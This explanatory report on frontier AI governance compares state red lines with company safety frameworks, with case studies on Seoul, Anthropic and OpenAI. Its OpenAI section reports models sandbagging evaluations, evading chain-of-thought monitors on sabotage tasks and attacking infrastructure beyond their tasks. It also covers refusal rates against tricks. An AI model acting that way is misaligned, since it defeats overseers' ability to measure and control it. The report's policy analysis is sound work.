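# AI rules in which states agree a short list of prohibitions and developers set the thresholds

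## What each layer decides, and why anyone would combine them

Governments and developers both make rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Governments pass laws and sign declarations about harms that AI must never cause, and some scientists and campaigners want them to go further and conclude an international agreement. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model abilities they consider dangerous, how they test for those abilities and what protections they add when they find them. At least twelve companies had published or announced a safety framework by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

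Some proposals and laws combine the two layers. States agree on a short list of prohibitions, and each developer decides what its own systems need in order to comply. This arrangement can be called a "hybrid design", though that is not an established term, and no single treaty, law or paper is known to contain all of it. Risk researchers worked out how to derive a model test from a given harm, scientists and campaigners drafted prohibitions, companies wrote the existing thresholds, and legislators have combined some of these parts.

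### One prohibition in four steps

One example of a prohibition is "no AI system may give substantial help in building a biological weapon". In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists included a similar rule, covering weapons of mass destruction, in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule as saying that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" such weapons.

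That is the first step, the forbidden outcome. Diplomats can sign it and a newspaper reader can understand it, but an engineer cannot yet do much with it. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "substantial", since any model that explains how viruses replicate gives a little help to everyone, including people who would misuse it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an essay by members of its council on AI, concedes that a ban on weapons advice is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

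The second step quantifies that word with a risk threshold, a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the idea to AI. It gives the example of a hypothetical company that deploys a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using the system's instructions. A risk threshold determines in advance whether that increase is too much.

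Nobody can measure a probability of that kind directly from a model. The model's abilities are easier to measure, so the third step restates the limit as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. A risk model connects the limit to the threshold through a chain of assumptions that turns a measured ability into an estimate of real-world harm. The chain has to be long because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) puts it, capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well the target can defend itself. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. A model may help a great deal with the reading and planning but change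 the overall danger very little if the attacker would still fail at the laboratory work.

The companies' wording at this third step is less exact than the theory. All three frameworks that Anterola and colleagues compare, the latest dated April 2026, are based on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI system's help. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale". The three passages describe roughly the same danger, and none sets a numerical threshold.

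The fourth step is the test and the safeguards that a bad result triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these pairs "if-then commitments". One kind of test is the uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. In Anthropic's trials, experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under a mark of 2 that the company had registered beforehand. A later model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

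Developers have mostly dealt with such doubt by assuming the worse case. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its lower threshold in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year, while saying it lacked definitive evidence. The "then" half of the commitment can include training the model to refuse, restricting who gets access, and tightening security around the model's weights (the files that would let a thief run it).

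Proposals differ on where authorship passes from states to developers. In the simplest version, states write the prohibition and companies write everything under it. Koessler and colleagues would eventually have regulators define the risk thresholds too, calling them "the most legitimate actors" to do so, though in 2024 they advised companies to start drafting thresholds themselves. The handover comes later still in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. There, policymakers, regulators and experts keep narrowing the grey area until a system can be tested against the line. Developers must then prove that they comply, but they choose very little besides their methods.

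In practice, hardly anyone has completed the second step, which is to write down the quantity that connects a prohibition agreed by states to a company's description of an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that risk thresholds in company frameworks are often implicit, so readers have to infer them from the company's chosen response. Jackson and colleagues judge that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" addresses the right danger but is too loose to enforce consistently.

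### When safeguards count and when they do not

Writers on the subject use its terms loosely. For example, Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* groups intolerable-risk thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines as related concepts, but one difference among them matters a lot for the hybrid design.

A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that stays forbidden whatever safeguards are in place. For their survey, Schuett and colleagues defined red lines in terms of model capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", and capability thresholds in terms of both capabilities and adequate mitigations. Suppose a model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, but its developer has added filters that reliably block every such request. The developer may release the model under a capability threshold, but not under a red line on that capability.

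The prohibition in the example can be read either way. It forbids *giving* help, which is a behaviour, so a model that always refuses complies. On that reading, safeguards are the means of obeying the rule, but they are no excuse if the model still helps someone. The OECD-site essay adopts this reading and requires the system to refuse even when users try to trick it, so good average performance is not enough. "Intolerable risk", a risk judged too great to accept, is similarly ambiguous. In the wording that companies accepted at the 2024 Seoul summit, severe risks are intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which makes the phrase closer to a capability threshold than to a red line.

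Splitting the decisions between states and developers makes most sense when states prohibit an outcome or a behaviour and let developers decide how capable a system must be before it becomes a realistic possibility. If states banned a capability itself, developers would have almost nothing to decide except how to test for it.

### The case for joining the layers, and the charges against each

How much added danger a society should accept in return for a useful technology is a value judgement, which is a reason to leave that decision to public authorities. Participants at a meeting convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, whose summary is also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, acknowledged that thresholds involve value judgements and that putting numbers on them can hide this. Developers have the better claim to the more technical decisions that follow, since they hold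 the models, employ many of the safety researchers and can run tests before anyone outside has access. Koessler and colleagues add that a rule that limits risk does not oblige regulators to prescribe particular safety measures, which could soon prove wrong.

Companies have their own reason to want common minimum rules. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations "provide similar levels of protection". A careful company with careless rivals bears the burden of its caution but gets little of the benefit.

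In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was very close to the hybrid design: governments and companies should both set thresholds, for example with governments fixing the outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds. Its mean score was −0.03. Thresholds set by companies alone scored −1.43 and by governments alone −0.42, while thresholds set by panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. The hybrid statement was not among the five that divided respondents most, so its score seems to reflect lukewarm opinion more than a split. The results suggest that many experts see problems with either party setting thresholds alone but don't conclude that the two together are enough.

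The charges against each approach alone are familiar. Each of them is a question to put to any scheme that claims to combine the two. Against agreements between states:

- Are they too slow? The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments for a political agreement by the end of 2026. That is about fifteen months, and a political agreement is still some way short of a treaty in force. Within the same period Anthropic brought out Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the space of 134 days.
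- Are they too vague? A text that many governments can sign tends to lean on words like "substantially", and each government can then read the word as it likes.
- Do they go out of date? The EU's AI Act singles out models for extra duties partly by the amount of computation used in training. Fourteen respondents to a public consultation that ran alongside the expert survey warned that limits of this type can quickly become obsolete, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less.
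- Can anyone verify them? The OECD-site essay asks whether developers of today's language models could prove that their systems will stay behind a given line, and answers "probably they cannot". A government without that proof from its own companies has none to offer a rival government.

Against company policies:

- Are they self-interested? The company that profits from a release also judges whether the release is too dangerous. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds drew the second-highest agreement in the whole survey, at 1.54.
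- Are they inconsistent? In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI, which had classed the model as "High" for cyber risk, introduced added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. By Anterola and colleagues' account this set off nothing under Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold.
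- Can a company revise them at will? An earlier version of that same policy had listed cyber attacks as a possible threshold still to be defined. The version of February 2026 dropped the category. *AI red lines: a research agenda*, a post on the Alignment Forum, complains that without clear, measurable definitions it is easy to "move the goalposts" for the next model.
- Does anyone enforce them? Many of the measures in the frameworks are voluntary, and Anterola and colleagues find no existing body with the power to audit companies against a shared minimum and penalise those that miss it.

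Combining the two layers might answer the criticisms of each, because the developers' thresholds would add technical detail to the states' prohibitions, and the prohibitions would give the thresholds public authority. It might equally produce a vague prohibition with self-serving thresholds, in which case no developer could ever be shown to have broken the rule.

### Where the designs differ

Governments would most obviously write the floor, by treaty or statute, but its content can also come from the companies. The Alignment Forum post proposes merging the thresholds that the large companies have already published, so that campaigners can say every major laboratory supports the result. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also calls for red lines that "build upon and enforce" voluntary corporate commitments. A floor built this way is easier to agree on, but it may demand no more than the companies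 had already conceded.

Designs also differ in what the floor prohibits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) discusses boundaries around applications, capabilities and behaviours. The World Economic Forum essay expects governments to enforce bans on uses mostly by punishing people afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. For forbidden behaviours of the system itself, it also expects design requirements before release.

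Arrangements can also differ in who, if anyone, approves the thresholds that developers write. A company may publish its thresholds without approval, or a regulator may have to accept them first. A regulator may also hold a veto over individual releases, a possibility that Koessler and colleagues raise for systems that exceed a risk threshold. If nobody approves the thresholds, the agreed prohibitions constrain a developer only as the developer interprets them.

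Checking is a separate job from approving. An independent verifier is a body outside the developer that checks whether thresholds and safeguards meet the rule. For deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold, the surveyed experts favoured accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79).

The last difference is what follows a breach, which may be a public notice, a duty to add safeguards, a fine or a halt. Experts largely agreed that a company whose system crosses a red line should pause development and deployment (1.27). Their score was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to how unreliable risk estimates still are.

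## The Seoul summit of 2024: two sets of promises and what became of them

In May 2024, governments and AI companies made separate promises about thresholds at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the UK co-chaired. On 21 May, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds for their own models. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union announced that they would also work on thresholds. Both groups set the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025, as their target date. The two documents closely resemble a first attempt at a hybrid design, but whether they amount to one depends on their wording.

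### What the ministers and the companies signed

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to "identify thresholds" at which the risk from a frontier system "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Their stated ambition was to have proposals ready for consideration before the French summit.

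The UK government described this in firmer terms in a press release the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers did not call the thresholds "shared" anywhere in the text they signed. This was arguably implied, since 27 governments that identify thresholds together would presumably end up with common ones. But none of them promised to adopt the resulting thresholds, and they named no lead government, drafting body or procedure for agreeing on them.

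The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help to non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and the ministers recalled the existing treaties against both. The other was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not mention cyber attacks, the field in which a developer would first declare that its highest threshold had been crossed.

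The companies were more specific. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserved in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company promises to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework must set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies may express these thresholds as model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or in other ways, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Each company must also explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk.

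Three further clauses bear on the hybrid design:

- On governments, companies should define thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters.
- On treaties, the thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party".
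- On stopping, companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

### Whether these clauses already join the two layers

The treaty clause comes closest. If a group of governments ever concluded an agreement on AI thresholds, every signatory company based in one of those countries would already have promised to bring its own thresholds into line. No such agreement existed in May 2024. The treaties that the ministers mentioned ban chemical and biological weapons but contain no guidance on how much help from a language model is too much. The ministers' own statement is a poor candidate too, since it contains only a plan to look for thresholds.

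The home-government clause is looser, because "as appropriate" lets the company decide when to ask and "input" obliges nobody to follow the answer. OpenAI would also consult the US government while Zhipu would consult the Chinese government, and the text provides no way to reconcile conflicting advice. China took part in the summit but is not listed among the states that signed the ministers' statement, so Zhipu accepted commitments at a summit where its own government signed nothing on thresholds.

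Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, said in the UK government press release that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". In a hybrid design, states decide what is unacceptable and developers work out when a model is getting close to it. The Seoul arrangement was close to the reverse. Governments took on the more descriptive question of when a risk counts as severe, and companies kept the judgement of when a severe risk is unacceptable. Public authorities have the better claim to make that judgement because it depends on values.

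The timetable made matters worse, because companies had to publish by the French summit and ministers hoped to have proposals for discussion shortly before it. Even if everything had gone to plan, most companies would have had to write their thresholds without knowing what governments would propose. Tech Monitor noted at the time that nobody had agreed a common, precise definition of the thresholds.

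So the Seoul texts leave room for an international minimum standard for company thresholds but do not set one. Whether the texts would ever lead to one depended on what governments did next.

### What governments produced

Neither the Paris summit of February 2025 nor the summit India hosted a year later is known to have produced a common set of thresholds. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began between the two summits, was still asking governments to reach a political agreement.

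However, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, held their workshop on thresholds in Paris. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum and two outside organisations, SaferAI and Humane Intelligence. The workshop's summary gives its writers' views and does not commit the OECD or its member countries to anything.

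Much of the discussion was about whether the precise, probabilistic limits used in aviation and nuclear power could work for AI. Participants saw two obstacles. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to count, and they are general-purpose, so it is hard to estimate all the risks they could pose. Somebody objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when it started to discuss thresholds. That is a fair reply to the first obstacle but doesn't address the second. A reactor has one purpose, so engineers can list the ways it might fail, but they can't do that for a system people use for everything from homework to network security.

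A more serious problem for the hybrid design was converting thresholds from one level of abstraction to another, such as a limit on risk into a limit on capability. Several participants said this is difficult, and developers would have to do it if states set a floor. According to the summary, uncertainty about how to do it has already led to a variety of approaches. Two honest companies could start from the same international limit and arrive at different thresholds, and a government would struggle to show that either had made a mistake.

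Participants found more agreement on which risks matter. Developers' frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks and systems that act autonomously. The summary calls this "an emerging consensus". Some participants warned of groupthink, and of holding every field to the same standard when cybercrime has a long record to study and autonomy risks have very little. Nine months after ministers said they would define dangerous capabilities, the best available list came from the companies' own documents.

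The workshop ended with open questions about how to measure, how to build consensus and how to respond, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" On paper, the companies had answered that question at Seoul, at least for when mitigation fails, by promising not to develop or deploy the model. Participants may have been thinking of what governments should do. There was no agreed public response to a breach when the first companies' frameworks fell due.

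### What companies produced

The companies did better, at least in numbers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed policies of this kind in 2023, tracks which companies have them. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By then four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

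METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also does not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices, which leaves ten of the original sixteen signatories with a framework it counts. The commitments had looked broader than the ministers' statement because a Chinese company had signed them, but none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

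METR also recorded which elements the twelve policies share. The last column below follows from its lists.

| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
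| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 | none |
| Arrangements for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Thresholds were the core of the Seoul commitments, but Cohere and Naver, both original signatories, published frameworks without capability thresholds. The Seoul text did allow other kinds of threshold. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had all agreed not to develop a model if they could not control its risks, yet METR finds no condition for halting development in their policies. Amazon promises only not to deploy such a model. The elements common to all twelve policies, including the power to change the policy, are the easiest to promise.

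Counting the promises also hides large differences in their strength. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia is in the same row, but it refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, but the word "uniquely" presumably exempts a model if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind may accept its security for a dangerous model as adequate if similar models receive the same level of security, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Under the first test, its standard can fall if the rest of the industry's does.

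xAI is unusual in giving numbers. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. On a test of honesty called MASK, the system's rate of dishonesty must be below one in two. These are the easiest thresholds in METR's collection for an outsider to check, which is what the Seoul text wanted. They also show that a threshold can be checkable without being demanding, since a model that lies on 49% of the honesty test would pass.

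The frameworks do overlap in the dangers they consider. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons in some form (all but Cohere's), and eleven cover cyber attacks (all but Naver's). Several also include AI that automates AI research, and fewer include systems that could replicate themselves or deceive their developers. A government that wanted to base a minimum standard on existing company practice could therefore find weapons assistance in almost every framework. It would find the ministers' other concern, evasion of human oversight, in fewer of them and in more varied language.

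OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives one example of how a company handles input from home governments. It lists "the U.S. government and its partners" among the sources whose feedback OpenAI may take into account when deciding which capabilities to track, along with OpenAI's own research, independent experts and industry bodies. This is consistent with the Seoul wording and leaves the decision with OpenAI.

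By late 2025, legislators and regulators in the EU and California had begun to require some of these elements, and METR quotes their rules alongside the companies' policies. But most of the promises about stopping were still voluntary, and no developer had yet faced a choice between keeping a promise and going ahead with a major model. Two developers faced something close to that choice in 2026.

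### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic has had a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Version 2.2, from May 2025, which METR quotes, specified what would happen if the company's protections fell behind its models. If a model turned out to need the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3 and the company could not put them in place immediately, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve faster substitutes that gave the same level of assurance. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the weakness was in security against theft, it would delete the model's weights.

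The policy also covered models still in training. If one matched or exceeded a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that it was sufficient. Few of the other policies METR collected give such concrete steps for keeping the Seoul promise not to develop a model.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

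Semafor's headline gives the motive as avoiding a slowdown, which recalls the problem of the careful company with careless rivals. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had addressed a related worry in its own framework, under which it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. But it must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The condition Semafor describes is different because it depends on Anthropic's position in the race, not on whether a rival has behaved carelessly.

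Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. The logic of the new rule supports that conclusion, although it rests on one company's decision. If every developer adopted the same condition, only a clear front-runner would ever have to stop. In a close race, when competition most tempts companies to cut corners, nobody would have to.

Anthropic's position has some merit. A promise that a company would probably break under pressure is worth less than it appears, and governments may be better off knowing in advance that no pause is coming. The argument for the change also supports a minimum standard for all companies. A company that cannot stop alone might be able to stop if its rivals had to stop too, and only a rule that covers all of them can require that.

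Anthropic's new condition seems to conflict with the Seoul clause on not developing a model at all, which has no exception for what competitors do. But in the opening paragraph of the commitments, as reproduced in AGORA, the companies reserved the right to let their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", evolve in the future. The promise about stopping is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company may retreat from it and stay within the commitments, as long as it gives its reasons in public. The exception does not cover the companies' separate promises to publish a framework and to follow current best practices, such as testing their models for severe threats and protecting unreleased model weights, but none of these obliges a company to stop. Nor do the three general outcomes that the commitments set. One of them is that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage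 risks", and a developer is unlikely to admit that it no longer does that.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April 2026, 3.3 in May, and a later 3.4. That makes nine versions since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Some of these revisions may be improvements, but a government that wanted to build on Anthropic's thresholds would first have to decide which version to use.

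### OpenAI and the word "halt"

OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the company kept its threshold, announced that a model had crossed it, slowed down, and then released the model.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for each type of danger. OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For a model that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

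Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. If a model reaches that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far.

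The threshold came into play in August 2026. Shortly before, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model that crossed the threshold, Astra, had no part in that incident, but the two events ran together in OpenAI's response:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused those internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
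- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this type was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.
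- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The whole sequence took 27 days, and only two of them fell between the formal designation and the release.

This was only partly the halt that OpenAI had promised. Astra work that met the new controls could continue from the start, and after the two-week pause OpenAI went on with smaller-scale training under stricter conditions. Its best defence is that the 2025 text requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards. By 18 August OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and many activities with Astra were still on hold until they met them. A stricter reader would answer that "halt further development" means all development, and that a company should finish writing its standard before it carries on. The text does not settle which reading is right, and nobody outside OpenAI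 had the authority to decide.

OpenAI's update did not go as it had expected. On the day of the second announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, it judged Astra by the same two conditions as in the 2025 version. OpenAI had reached the top of its own scale under rules it already considered too narrow.

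Its case for release was that the safeguards now reduced the risk enough. The evidence for the capability was strong. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and in a well-defended operating system it chained several flaws together to gain full control. The evidence for the safeguards was of several kinds:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
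- OpenAI modelled one test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
- Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorised.
- OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions back. A small group of testers would get them first, and defenders would follow through a controlled access programme called Daybreak Blue.

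OpenAI also argued that such a model helps defenders find and repair flaws. The company admitted that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model and did not publish a pass mark beside them. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one trick in twelve got past the model itself, which is why OpenAI added further layers. Nobody can tell from the 2025 framework whether that is good enough, because OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. A group of OpenAI's leaders makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", under the framework's rules, which METR quotes.

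The monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. That is reassuring about the model's ordinary behaviour, but less so about the monitors, which are there for when a model does not behave as expected.

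The threshold still had some effect. OpenAI delayed a flagship model, held back its largest training run and accepted monitoring that it estimated used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the framework, because the Hugging Face break-in would have forced some of it anyway. The monitoring of all of Astra's tool use, at least, followed directly from the finding that Astra might be Critical.

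The Seoul formula permitted the release because the company judged that it had adequately mitigated the risk, whereas a red line on the capability itself would have prohibited it whatever the safeguards. Governments could have left the company less room for judgement by agreeing what adequate mitigation of a severe cyber risk requires, or at least what counts as a severe cyber risk. Their Seoul statement did not mention cyber attacks among its examples, but they could have added them to the thresholds they planned to propose in Paris. In September 2026, OpenAI's own test was the only published one for how dangerous Astra's cyber abilities were and whether the safeguards were enough.

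## Attempts to write one common definition of intolerable risk

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and ministers planned to look for thresholds of their own. Neither said how much risk is intolerable. Several groups of researchers tried to supply a definition, most of them before the Paris summit of February 2025, when governments might still have adopted a common text.

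The most detailed attempt came from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) made recommendations to both developers and governments, after a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. They wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and, in their view, the harms are bad enough that policy has to prevent them, not just respond to them.

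In a hybrid design, governments would need a common definition to identify the harms they were prohibiting, and developers would need it to work out what the prohibition meant for a particular model. Researchers have made much more progress on identifying the harms than on applying the prohibition to models.

### Which harms to include

Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". These harms may result from deliberate misuse, system failures or an unintended chain of events. Their eight categories are CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity (including sexual images of children), discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption.

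The list was narrower in their November 2024 draft, which covered only malicious use of a model's capabilities. The workshops and recent policy documents, including a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, persuaded them that the most likely serious harm would build up gradually, as institutions adopt AI in fields that matter to people's lives. Discrimination by a widely used model is one example. They also worried that thresholds for spectacular misuse would draw attention away from harm that models already do.

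Those are good reasons to regulate such harms, but a list that includes them is hard to use as a shared minimum. Governments that already ban biological weapons can readily agree that an AI system must not help to build them, but they seem much less likely to agree on which changes to social norms are unwelcome. Raman and colleagues observe that the appetite for risk differs between sectors, institutions and countries, and that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic elsewhere. They expect policymakers to apply their own social and cultural perspectives when choosing categories, and offer their work as a starting point for others' deliberations.

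The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed a much shorter list in *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit. It urged governments to adopt interim thresholds for three abilities: helping to synthesize biological agents, self-replicating, and altering and improving the model's own code. It also proposed an upper limit on the computing power used in training. CFG took these indicators from existing regulation and developers' own frameworks. Experts would later turn them into numerical benchmarks where possible, and future summits would revise them. CFG argued that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus when experimental data are scarce.

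Three abilities are easier to agree on than eight categories of harm, but CFG's list omits cyber attacks, which the leading developers' frameworks already covered. CFG treats the thresholds as signals that a model "may pose particularly significant risks", and does not specify what a developer must do once a model has crossed one. The thresholds are also qualitative, so two regulators could disagree about whether a model that corrects an error in its own software has altered its own code.

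Some evidence suggests that governments have since moved towards the narrower kind of list. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites frontier risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance in the EU and India. It also cites a statement by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. These are signs that governments agree on the subject matter, but they can all legislate on AI and biological weapons and still tolerate very different amounts of risk.

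### What would cross the line

Raman and colleagues recommend at least one threshold for every category. The right-hand column below gives the main decision still needed before two developers could apply the threshold the same way.

| Category | A model is over the threshold if it… | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals | how much is "substantially" |
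| Cyber attacks | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, outpaces defenders, or exposes new kinds of target | which attacks are highly sophisticated |
| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape with its own weights, do open-ended research that helps improve models, greatly speed up sensitive research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons | how much acceleration is too much |
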